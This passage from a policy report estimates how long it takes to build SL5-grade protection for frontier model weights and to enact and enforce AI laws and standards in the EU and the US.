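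The amended standard is also narrower than RAND's SL3, which covers insider threats by definition. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Thiergart cited a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. The narrower scope could still be reasonable if the model would not make the excluded insiders much more dangerous, but an insider can also steal weights for someone else.

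A planner can use 20 months as a rough estimate of how long a well-funded developer needs to protect its model weights against outside criminals. For protection that also covers well-placed employees, the ASL-3 record shows only that 20 months were not enough for Anthropic to claim it.

### SL5 buildings and networks

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that some of the work towards it "may require years". The standard that Thiergart and colleagues drafted in March 2026 shows what would take that long, starting with the building.

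SL5 rooms would follow many of US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where staff handle secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, and there are normally no windows. People enter through two sets of interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind them. The rooms also need radio shielding and their own power conditioning, because computers leak information through radio signals and power lines. Racks that hold protected models need a second shield that weakens these signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion.

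Builders have to design most of this security into the structure, and its outer layers affect where a developer can build. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND report, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of a leading AI system and defend it against a determined, highly capable state. Nevo proposes a feasibility study, then small prototypes that can run models but not train them from scratch, and finally full-scale sites costing tens of billions of dollars. Each stage depends on the one before, so their durations add up.

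The US National Security Agency's data centre in Utah is a reasonable comparison for the last stage. Construction took more than three years, from January 2011 to 2014, not counting design and site selection. A developer that started building a similar facility in March 2026, when the draft standard came out, would finish in about 2029. AI companies often build faster than governments, but they have little experience with this kind of shielding.

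Electrical equipment can take as long to arrive as the building takes to construct. In 2024, US buyers of large transformers commonly waited one and a half to four years. A developer that adapts a data centre it is already planning may have its transformers on order, while one that needs a new remote site has to order them and wait.

The network inside the building would have no connection to the outside. Within it, the standard places the weights in even more isolated areas called weight enclaves, each in a single building. If two sites need to exchange more data than the enclave's outgoing limit allows, someone has to carry it on encrypted disks. Other traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

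A developer can buy the encryption devices, but it also has to change how its researchers work. Today a researcher might try some code on a model, see an error and try again within a minute. Inside an enclave, nobody may write code interactively, and every program must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs. Researchers could still experiment more freely elsewhere on the secure network, away from the weights.

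These rules might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites could exchange updates once a day on physical disks, but they call the idea speculative. A developer that depends on multi-site training would have to solve this research problem before it could work at SL5, and nobody knows how long that would take.

Selling access to an SL5 model is harder still. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, and recommended developing special hardware that would make this possible. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could keep serving a model under SL5. The draft standard is mainly for a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research.

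### Accelerators and the test of confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects weights while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted data in a part of the hardware that the rest of the computer can't read. The chip can also prove to a remote user which software it is running, so the user can refuse to send the weights to a machine that someone has tampered with.

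RAND's interviewees overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, and in mid-2024 RAND called it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production. About 21 months later, Thiergart and colleagues still found several gaps in commercial products. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area of the computer's main processor to isolate memory and check code, whereas SL5 requires the accelerator to do both itself. The manufacturers' security claims also exclude physical attacks. An attacker might also get data out by combining several approved operations that are harmless on their own.

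This is only a partial test of RAND's judgement, because RAND listed confidential computing as an SL4 measure and the gaps are measured against SL5. Products with some of the protection were already available. Nvidia described confidential computing on its H100 accelerator in August 2023, 31 months before the draft standard. "Near-term" may therefore have been right for a useful version of the technology and wrong for one that can withstand a top state with physical access, so a lead time is of little use unless the attacker is specified.

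A manufacturer has to include the security features before tapeout, when it sends the finished design to the factory. Nvidia announced its Hopper generation in March 2022 and Blackwell in March 2024, so a developer that misses one generation may wait about two years for the next. The manufacturer also has to agree to add the features. They take up engineering time that could go into speed, and most customers don't face SL5 attackers.

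Developers may be able to solve one of the problems without the manufacturer. They could merge many small operations into larger ones, called fused kernels, and allow only those they have checked for leaks, so that an attacker has fewer pieces to combine. Thiergart and colleagues warn that this could make the software more complex. It also doesn't protect the chip from someone who opens it up. Another approach, Ascend-CC, leaves the main processor out of the trusted part of the system, but it is a 2024 research design that developers can't buy in bulk.

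### Staff and suppliers

The draft standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. People at every level fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and checks on those at the top two levels also include interviews with people who know them. The employer repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them must always be present.

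That rule alone requires many vetted staff. Keeping two people in one secure area around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, or at least nine people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. They all have to pass the checks before the site can open, and some candidates will fail or refuse.

A US Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average in 2024. Thiergart considers the government process too slow for the AI industry and notes that many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. Private checks could be quicker, but private employers don't have access to intelligence agencies' information. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

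If it can't, developers will need help from the government, possibly including new legal powers. Nevo cites as a precedent the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power in the United States. State laws in California and Illinois also restrict some of the monitoring that the standard calls for. Eight months is therefore a fair estimate for checking one person under an existing system, but creating the system could take much longer, particularly if a legislature has to act first.

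Supplier checks are difficult because the developer doesn't control most of the companies involved. It has to put security terms into its contracts, get its suppliers to impose the same terms on their own suppliers, and investigate companies four or five steps down the supply chain. It then has to inspect important parts for tampering, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. RAND's SL5 benchmark goes further and limits hardware to parts that the developer makes itself or buys from an extremely reliable source.

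Moving the whole supply chain to the United States would reduce the number of companies to worry about, but Thiergart said there was no time for that. She wants other controls to compensate for parts that a developer can't fully trust. Nevo suggests that the government could stockpile critical AI components, as it does with oil. The components would then be made before an emergency, though production itself would be no faster. Supplier checks are the security measure with the least basis for a numerical time estimate, because each company in the chain can delay the work for its own reasons.

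### The dates on offer

No developer or government is publicly known to have a working SL5 site for AI, so nobody has measured the full lead time. The available dates are all estimates or targets.

| Source | Time or date given | Type |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, mid-2024 | Five years, as an example, or about mid-2029 if work had begun at once | Expert estimate |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Within three years, or by May 2028 | Target |
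| Nevo | Two to three years of coordinated government work | Proposed target |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | Target |

The rough agreement among these figures is weak evidence, because they come from a small, overlapping group of people. They also cover different work. RAND left measures that needed new research out of its SL5 benchmark, so its five-year estimate mostly covers engineering and construction. Thiergart and colleagues include measures that depend on research, such as reliable detection of hidden attacks in training data, yet their date is no later than RAND's. Either they expect the research to go well or they would accept an SL5 with some parts missing.

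One step toward SL5, turning its description into a preliminary standard, is known to have taken about 21 months. RAND published the description in mid-2024, and the task force's first draft appeared in March 2026. The draft covers only the slowest measures and leaves major questions open, and developers still have to build what it describes.

Of the two years in the task force's target, 2029 looks more realistic for a site that can train large models. Construction, chip design and vetting can happen at the same time, but construction alone would take until about 2029 for a building like the one in Utah. A late request to a chip manufacturer could delay the site further. A small site that only runs finished models could be ready earlier.

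Even 2028 might be too late for the task force's purpose. Thiergart and colleagues quote a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI might be only one to two years from building its own successor without human help. On that estimate, SL5 would be needed between January 2027 and January 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the default path, SL5 will probably not arrive before automated AI research does.

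Some of RAND's interviewees disagreed that stopping states takes several years. At one extreme, experts thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker. If so, a developer could be ready for states almost as soon as it is ready for criminals. At the other extreme, experts said no system could ever seriously hinder a top state's priority operation, in which case no lead time would be long enough.

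The first view is hard to reconcile with RAND's list of successful attacks on US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. The second view is harder to dismiss, since even RAND defines SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. But a defence that sometimes fails can still be worth having. If it forces a state to spend years and risk exposing its best methods, the state will attempt fewer thefts, and any model it does steal may be out of date by then.

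Testing SL5 is difficult as well, since few private testers can imitate a top intelligence service. A year without a detected breach is weak evidence of security, because RAND reports that most advanced, persistent attackers go undetected for years. Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, break-ins and insider credentials. Without an agreement for such tests, a developer could implement the whole standard and still not know whether it works.

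### Preparing for activation within six months

If SL5 were always in force, researchers would lose access to the internet, wait for their code to pass review and do some of their work in windowless rooms. The task force therefore wants developers to build the parts that take longest early and leave the most disruptive rules off until a model needs them. The six months it allows for activation, or three to six according to the Institute for Security and Technology, would cover only turning on those rules.

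On the day of the decision, the developer would already need a finished site, suitable accelerators, a core of vetted staff, and suppliers under contract. It could then spend the six months moving the weights, cutting network connections, switching researchers to the new tools and testing everything. The draft standard gives no schedule for these tasks.

The developer also needs to predict that a model will be dangerous, because it has to decide six months before the weights exist, when training may not have started. If it waits for test results from the finished model, the weights will be exposed for up to six months. Nevo's prototype sites could help by giving developers somewhere to move a model in an emergency if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

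Some secrets may leak before activation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the theft of the methods that developers use to build better models. These methods can be very valuable to a rival. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. But a method can fit in a few lines of code or in one researcher's memory, so limiting outgoing data does little to protect it.

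The main defence is to divide the knowledge among employees so that few people know all of it. A company used to open discussion can't take back what its staff shared before it activated SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers that may eventually need the strictest protection to plan the slow parts now, even if full implementation is years away.

Early preparation means paying for something that may never be used. Nevo argues that preparing early wouldn't slow AI development, since developers could keep working normally until activation. It would still take money and engineers' time, and he doubts that companies will pay for enough of it themselves. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and it falls behind if it spends heavily on security while its competitors don't. This is his main reason for wanting the government to pay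 for research and build the first sites.

### What developers have promised

Developers' published policies in 2025 gave little sign that they were preparing for SL5. Nevo points out that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee. He writes that OpenAI committed to no specific security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

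A company's actual security may be better than its policy promises. Thiergart's estimate that most leading developers were already working towards SL3 suggests that some were ahead of their commitments. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed to the draft SL5 standard, but this doesn't oblige either company to build anything, and the task force notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse the standard.

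Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. The roadmap sets public goals that the company can revise, whereas its earlier policies made firmer commitments. One of its security goals is to launch research into unconventional ways of achieving much stronger protection. Starting this research early is sensible if existing methods can't stop a top state, but the goal doesn't commit Anthropic to finishing it. Anthropic could meet the goal on time and still have no shielded building, no suitable chips and no date by which its weights would be safe from a state.

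## Legislation: from first proposal to enforceable duty

A company can revise its own safety roadmap whenever it likes. A law can take that freedom away, but only once its duties apply and someone can punish a breach, and both can come long after the vote. The European Union's AI Act came into force 39 months after it was proposed, and officials could enforce its rules on general-purpose models only after 63 months. Illinois passed a law on the most advanced models within about five months in 2026, but its most demanding requirement, a yearly outside audit, starts only in 2028.

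### The five stages of a law

A law's lead time has five parts:

lead time = drafting + passage + wait for entry into force + wait for first duties + wait for power to punish

Drafting ends when someone formally proposes a text. Passage ends when the last institution or official with a veto approves it. Entry into force makes the text law, but its requirements may not apply yet. None of the AI Act's requirements applied on the day it entered into force, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Timeline of key dates* (2024).

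Some steps between proposal and enforcement can involve no wait. In Illinois, the attorney general can sue over a duty from the day it applies, while the EU set a one-year gap between when its duties for general-purpose models apply and when they can be enforced.

Drafting is the hardest part to measure because nobody records when it starts. The European Commission published a white paper on AI regulation in February 2020, 14 months before it proposed the AI Act, which suggests that drafting took more than a year. State legislators can be quicker because they borrow from one another. Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois based its law on those of California and New York. The counts below start at the formal proposal.

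### The EU AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Separate duties cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The current dates in the table come from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The original high-risk dates come from an early edition of *Application of the AI Act*, a guide by the Belgian telecoms regulator BIPT.

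| Stage | Date | Months since proposal | Months since entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 | 0 |
| First prohibitions apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 | 6 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 51 | 12 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 | 24 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 79 (originally 63) | 40 (originally 24) |
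| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 87 (originally 75) | 48 (originally 36) |

The general-purpose rules matter most for dangerous capabilities, because they cover the models that might help someone build a weapon. These rules applied 51 months after the Act was proposed and became enforceable after 63 months. During the 12 months in between, the Commission could not punish developers for ignoring their duties. The gap was longer for the prohibitions, which applied from February 2025. The Commission dates the start of their enforcement to August 2026, 18 months later, although BIPT lists the Act's penalty provisions among those that applied from August 2025.

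Even 51 months may overstate how long the general-purpose rules took. The 2021 proposal had no separate chapter on such models, and legislators added one during the negotiations, when the bill was already well advanced. If they had needed a new bill, they would have had to go through the whole process from the beginning.

These duties took effect on schedule even though the supporting code of practice for general-purpose models was late. When the Act entered into force, the European Commission (2024) expected to finish the code by April 2025. It came out on 10 July, which left developers 23 days to study the final version before the duties applied.

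In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone the high-risk dates, partly because the technical standards that firms would use to comply were late. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the law's entry into force to 27 July, six days before the first of the high-risk duties would otherwise have applied.

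The EU took about eight months to postpone duties that had taken more than three years to enact. Changing dates in an existing law is a much smaller job than writing the law, and everyone was under pressure to finish before the August deadline. But the postponement also rewarded firms that had done nothing by giving them another 16 months, while firms that had prepared for August 2026 had spent their money early. Firms may now be less inclined to prepare on time for December 2027.

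The Omnibus also introduced some faster rules, banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people who haven't consented. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, about four months after the Omnibus entered into force. A ban on a clearly described product doesn't need a technical standard or a certifying body, so it can take effect sooner than a duty to manage risk well.

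### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws on frontier models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose ones. All three did it in less than ten months from the introduction of a bill:

| Law | Bill introduced | Governor signed | In force | Months to signature | Months to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 9 | 12 |
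| The same law, counted from SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 20 | 23 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 9 | 22 |
| Illinois, SB 315, counted from SB 3312 | 3 February 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 5 | 11 |

The second row covers a failed attempt, SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, then introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Counting from SB 1047 instead of SB 53 more than doubles the time to signature.

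The longer count is the better guide for planning a law, because the debate over SB 1047 laid the groundwork for SB 53. Even that count understates how long it takes to enact what was first proposed, because SB 53 requires less than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits from January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. The first state audit duty for frontier developers starts in Illinois in January 2028, 47 months after Wiener introduced SB 1047. It will also apply to Californian companies, because the Illinois law covers large developers that operate a frontier model even partly in Illinois.

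Illinois's SB 315 took 17 months to become law, but that figure is a misleading measure of how long AI legislation takes because the bill had nothing to do with AI for most of that time. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including cybersecurity regulation* records that the original bill, dated 24 January 2025, made only technical changes to a lending law. Senators later replaced the whole text with rules for frontier AI and passed it on 21 May 2026. The House passed it within eight days, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

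The AI rules began in an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which a senator filed on 3 February 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3312*, 2026). It never reached a vote, and the Senate sent it back to committee the day after passing SB 315. Anyone who looked up only SB 3312 would find a failed bill, although most of its subject matter had just passed in SB 315. The five months in the table run from the February filing, the fairest starting point on the public record. The official summary of SB 3312 doesn't mention audits, so legislators settled the audit requirement, the strictest part of the law, in even less time.

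In New York the governor caused much of the delay. The legislature passed RAISE in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) dates Governor Kathy Hochul's signature to December, six months later. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that bills can wait because the governor can demand changes in return for a signature, and the legislature then makes them in a separate bill. Hochul has demanded such changes to about one in seven of the bills sent to her, including RAISE, so the text she signed in December was not the final one.

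These durations also leave out states where nothing passed. In Utah, a similar bill cleared a House committee without dissent in 2026 but died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House had written to the Senate majority leader calling the bill "unfixable". The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to try again in the coming session, so Utah's process will take at least a year longer than the second bill's record will suggest. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most of the bills did not concern frontier models, but a success rate of about 12% is a reason not to plan around any one bill passing.

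Planners can include the chance of failure in their estimates. Suppose a bill has an even chance of passing in each annual session, and its sponsor reintroduces it every time it fails. On average it will fail once before it passes, which adds a year, and it has a one in eight chance of failing three years running. A planner who wants to be 90% sure of having the law has to allow for four sessions, even if the successful bill takes only nine months.

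### Congress since June 2026

Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would require developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

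Despite much alarm about AI, no statute passed in the months that followed. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In October, Anthropic privately circulated a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model, but only if a disaster was both foreseeable and imminent, and big enough to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates objected that this was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and the company promised to reconsider the thresholds, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

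After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. On 19 November she published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. On 2 December, six months after the discussion draft, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

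Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Future estimates of how long a law took will miss at least seven months of work if they start with the new bill. The new Democratic majorities will also fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If every member voted, they would need 11 more votes in the Senate and about 30 more in the House. A federal law in 2027 therefore probably requires the agreement of President Trump, who spent the autumn arguing for self-policing.

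### Faster instruments

A president can issue an executive order in days. In May 2026 Politico published a draft that gave the US government 90 days to examine advanced models before release. Trump postponed the signing after industry objected, then signed a revised version on 2 June, 11 days after the draft came out. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the final text cut the review to 30 days, and Newsday (2026) noted that developers could decline it.

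On 9 September, 99 days after the signature, advocates were still asking the White House to publish the framework for these reviews (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without it, outsiders could not check whether the reviews were any good.

Executive orders also last only as long as presidents want them to. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on his first day in office, and the June 2026 order restored part of it. Congress can also repeal a statute, but that takes a vote in each chamber and usually the president's consent.

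An executive order mainly directs federal agencies, and a president needs authority from an existing statute to impose duties on companies. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 29 September, is an extreme case. It requires agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which they can do at once, but it does not require developers to change anything.

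On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 17 days after Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry to slow down. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. In principle, this gives the United States outside audits about 15 months before Illinois requires them.

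The accord came together that quickly because it has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and acknowledged that it can't be legally enforced, as Financial Express' *Trump renames AI to 'Super Intelligence'* reports. It also covers only those who chose to sign. The head of Microsoft attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The text allows for governments to turn its measures into law later, which might shorten the drafting of a statute, but until then the companies that most need an auditor are the most likely to hire a lenient one.

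Federal agencies have continued to rely on voluntary measures. On 16 October three of them published ten recommended practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. A new Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence promised a report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

China's ministries can write binding rules quickly. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI services on 11 April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August, four months later. In October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of export restrictions. They invited comments until 15 November, but exporters had to register the listed technologies in the meantime, as ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026) reports.

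China gives up some stability and scrutiny for this speed. The 2023 rules are officially "interim", their final version was milder than the draft, and the regulator can rewrite them as quickly as it wrote them. Affected companies also have little chance to challenge a rule in court. The regulator was also building on earlier legislation, since many of the penalties in the 2023 rules rely on cybersecurity and data laws that China had passed years before.

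Western governments can also act quickly when an older statute gives them the power. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used consumer-protection law to demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safeguards and recent security incidents. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October over claims that it had misled people about ChatGPT's safety. Such cases may give voluntary promises some legal weight, because a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't use could be deceiving its customers. But they mostly come after the harm, and they pose less risk to a company that promises nothing.

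Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) describes a directive from Virginia's governor under which a state task force will ask AI companies for the confidential reports they have already given to regulators in New York and Europe. The task force can start immediately, but it would have much less to ask for if New York and the EU had not passed laws first.

### When a duty changes what developers do

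The three state bills that succeeded took five to nine months to pass. Duties that make a developer do something new can take closer to years. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, sets out the difference in detail.

From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. A system card, the document that many already publish with a release, counts if it contains the required information, so little will change for those companies. The rules on incidents are more demanding, because developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

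The harder duties start on 1 January 2028. A large developer must then write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Every year it must hire an auditor who has no financial stake in it and can read the unredacted documents. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until late 2028 or later. The state agency's first report is due by 1 January 2029, 35 months after a senator filed the original bill.

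Even then the penalties may be too small to change a large company's plans. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the law's main duties cover companies with revenue above $500 million. For the smallest of these companies, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU law took longer to put in place and allows much larger fines, but two laws are too few to show that larger fines require a longer process.

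Developers may act before they have to. A company that expects an auditor in 2028 has good reason to start keeping proper records in 2027, and this preparation could protect people before the duty applies. No one knows how many companies will prepare early, and the EU's postponement gives them a reason to wait.

A long wait also gives opponents time to change the law. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Five months later, an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes that Hochul signed RAISE a week after that order. The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it, would stop states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers, while Trahan's revised outline would allow stricter state duties. If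 Congress passed the original version in 2027, Illinois could lose its audits before the first auditor started work, and the public would have to wait for federal audits.

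## Standards, auditors and public institutions: why rules need years of preparation

Even if Illinois keeps its audits, a duty to manage catastrophic risk does little until people agree on what good management looks like and someone can check it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of seven sets of US security rules, found that all seven depended on a capable institution, written requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. Legislators can write the penalties into the law, but the other three usually take further work, often after it passes.

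Suppose a law requires developers to protect model weights "adequately". A developer needs a technical standard to know whether that means stopping criminals or states. Without one, two inspectors could reach opposite verdicts on the same company. Inspectors also need the skill to test the developer's systems, access to them, and the legal power to act if the developer refuses.

The first technical standard for the EU AI Act took 41 months from formal request to legal effect. New AI institutes in Britain and the United States published test results within about a year, but they had no power to make developers cooperate.

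### The AI Act's harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that supports a law. Companies don't have to follow it, but if a company does, authorities must presume that it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. This presumption starts when the European Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten topics, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. These standards are for high-risk systems, not general-purpose models.

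The Commission issued a draft request for standards on 20 May 2022, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request*. The planned completion date has since changed three times.

| When planners set the date | Planned finish |
|---|---|
| May 2022, draft request | End of 2024 or early 2025 |
| May 2023, formal request | 30 April 2025 |
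| June 2025, revised request | 31 August 2025 |
| October 2025, emergency measures | Last quarter of 2026 |

The April 2025 date comes from the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), and the August date from its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The August date was unrealistic from the start and a poor basis for planning. CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays in September 2024, and *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported in April that they expected to finish in 2026. The Commission still adopted the August deadline on 23 June, 69 days before it fell due.

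The first standard to arrive, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work on an AI system. The draft went out for public comment on 30 October 2025, 50 days late, according to CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission listed it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The listing came 41 months after the formal request and almost 53 after the draft request. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with just one article of the Act.

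Other topics are well behind. The cybersecurity draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026). Work on the risk-management standard began in April 2024, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. DIN closed its public consultation on the draft on 11 November 2026.

EN 18286, the quality-management standard, took 349 days to go from public comment to legal effect. At that pace, the cybersecurity standard would take effect in April 2027 and the risk-management standard in late August 2027, about three months before the first high-risk duties apply. One finished standard is weak evidence for a forecast, and risk management may well provoke more argument than quality management. The Commission's request for the standards expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it again.

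According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission's original Omnibus proposal would have started the high-risk duties only once standards and other support were available. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. A fixed date stops a slow committee from delaying the law indefinitely, but companies may have to comply before they have a standard to follow.

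### Where the 41 months went

Experts on a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC write a draft in working groups. They then send it to national standards bodies for a public enquiry, deal with the comments and normally hold a formal vote. After publication, the European Commission checks the text against the Act, a step its *General FAQ* describes as a review of substance.

For EN 18286, 29 of the 41 months passed before the public enquiry. Approval took about another seven and a half months, publication one month and the Commission's review three. Most of the time went on agreeing a draft, so a faster Commission review would have saved little.

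Smith, who writes a newsletter on the subject, blames the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources, and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. The work was also new. Product-safety standards usually deal with physical hazards, but the AI Act also requires companies to manage risks to fundamental rights. The Commission acknowledged that nobody had written detailed technical specifications of this kind before, including repeatable test methods.

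In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed the committee to skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then be left for the next version. The change may have helped, because CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that EN 18286 completed formal approval on 11 June 2026, nearly six months before its listed due date.

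The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A standard can in practice decide what a law requires, so people affected by an AI system have good reason to want a say in the standard.

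A comparison with another EU law casts doubt on how much the Commission gained by starting early on standards for the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requested standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. The first was published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That was 21 months after the request, compared with 38 months for the AI Act. Counted from when each law was finished, however, both took about 25 months. The AI committee may have been unable to settle much until it had the final text, or its subject may have been harder and the early start made up for that, but two cases are too few to show which.

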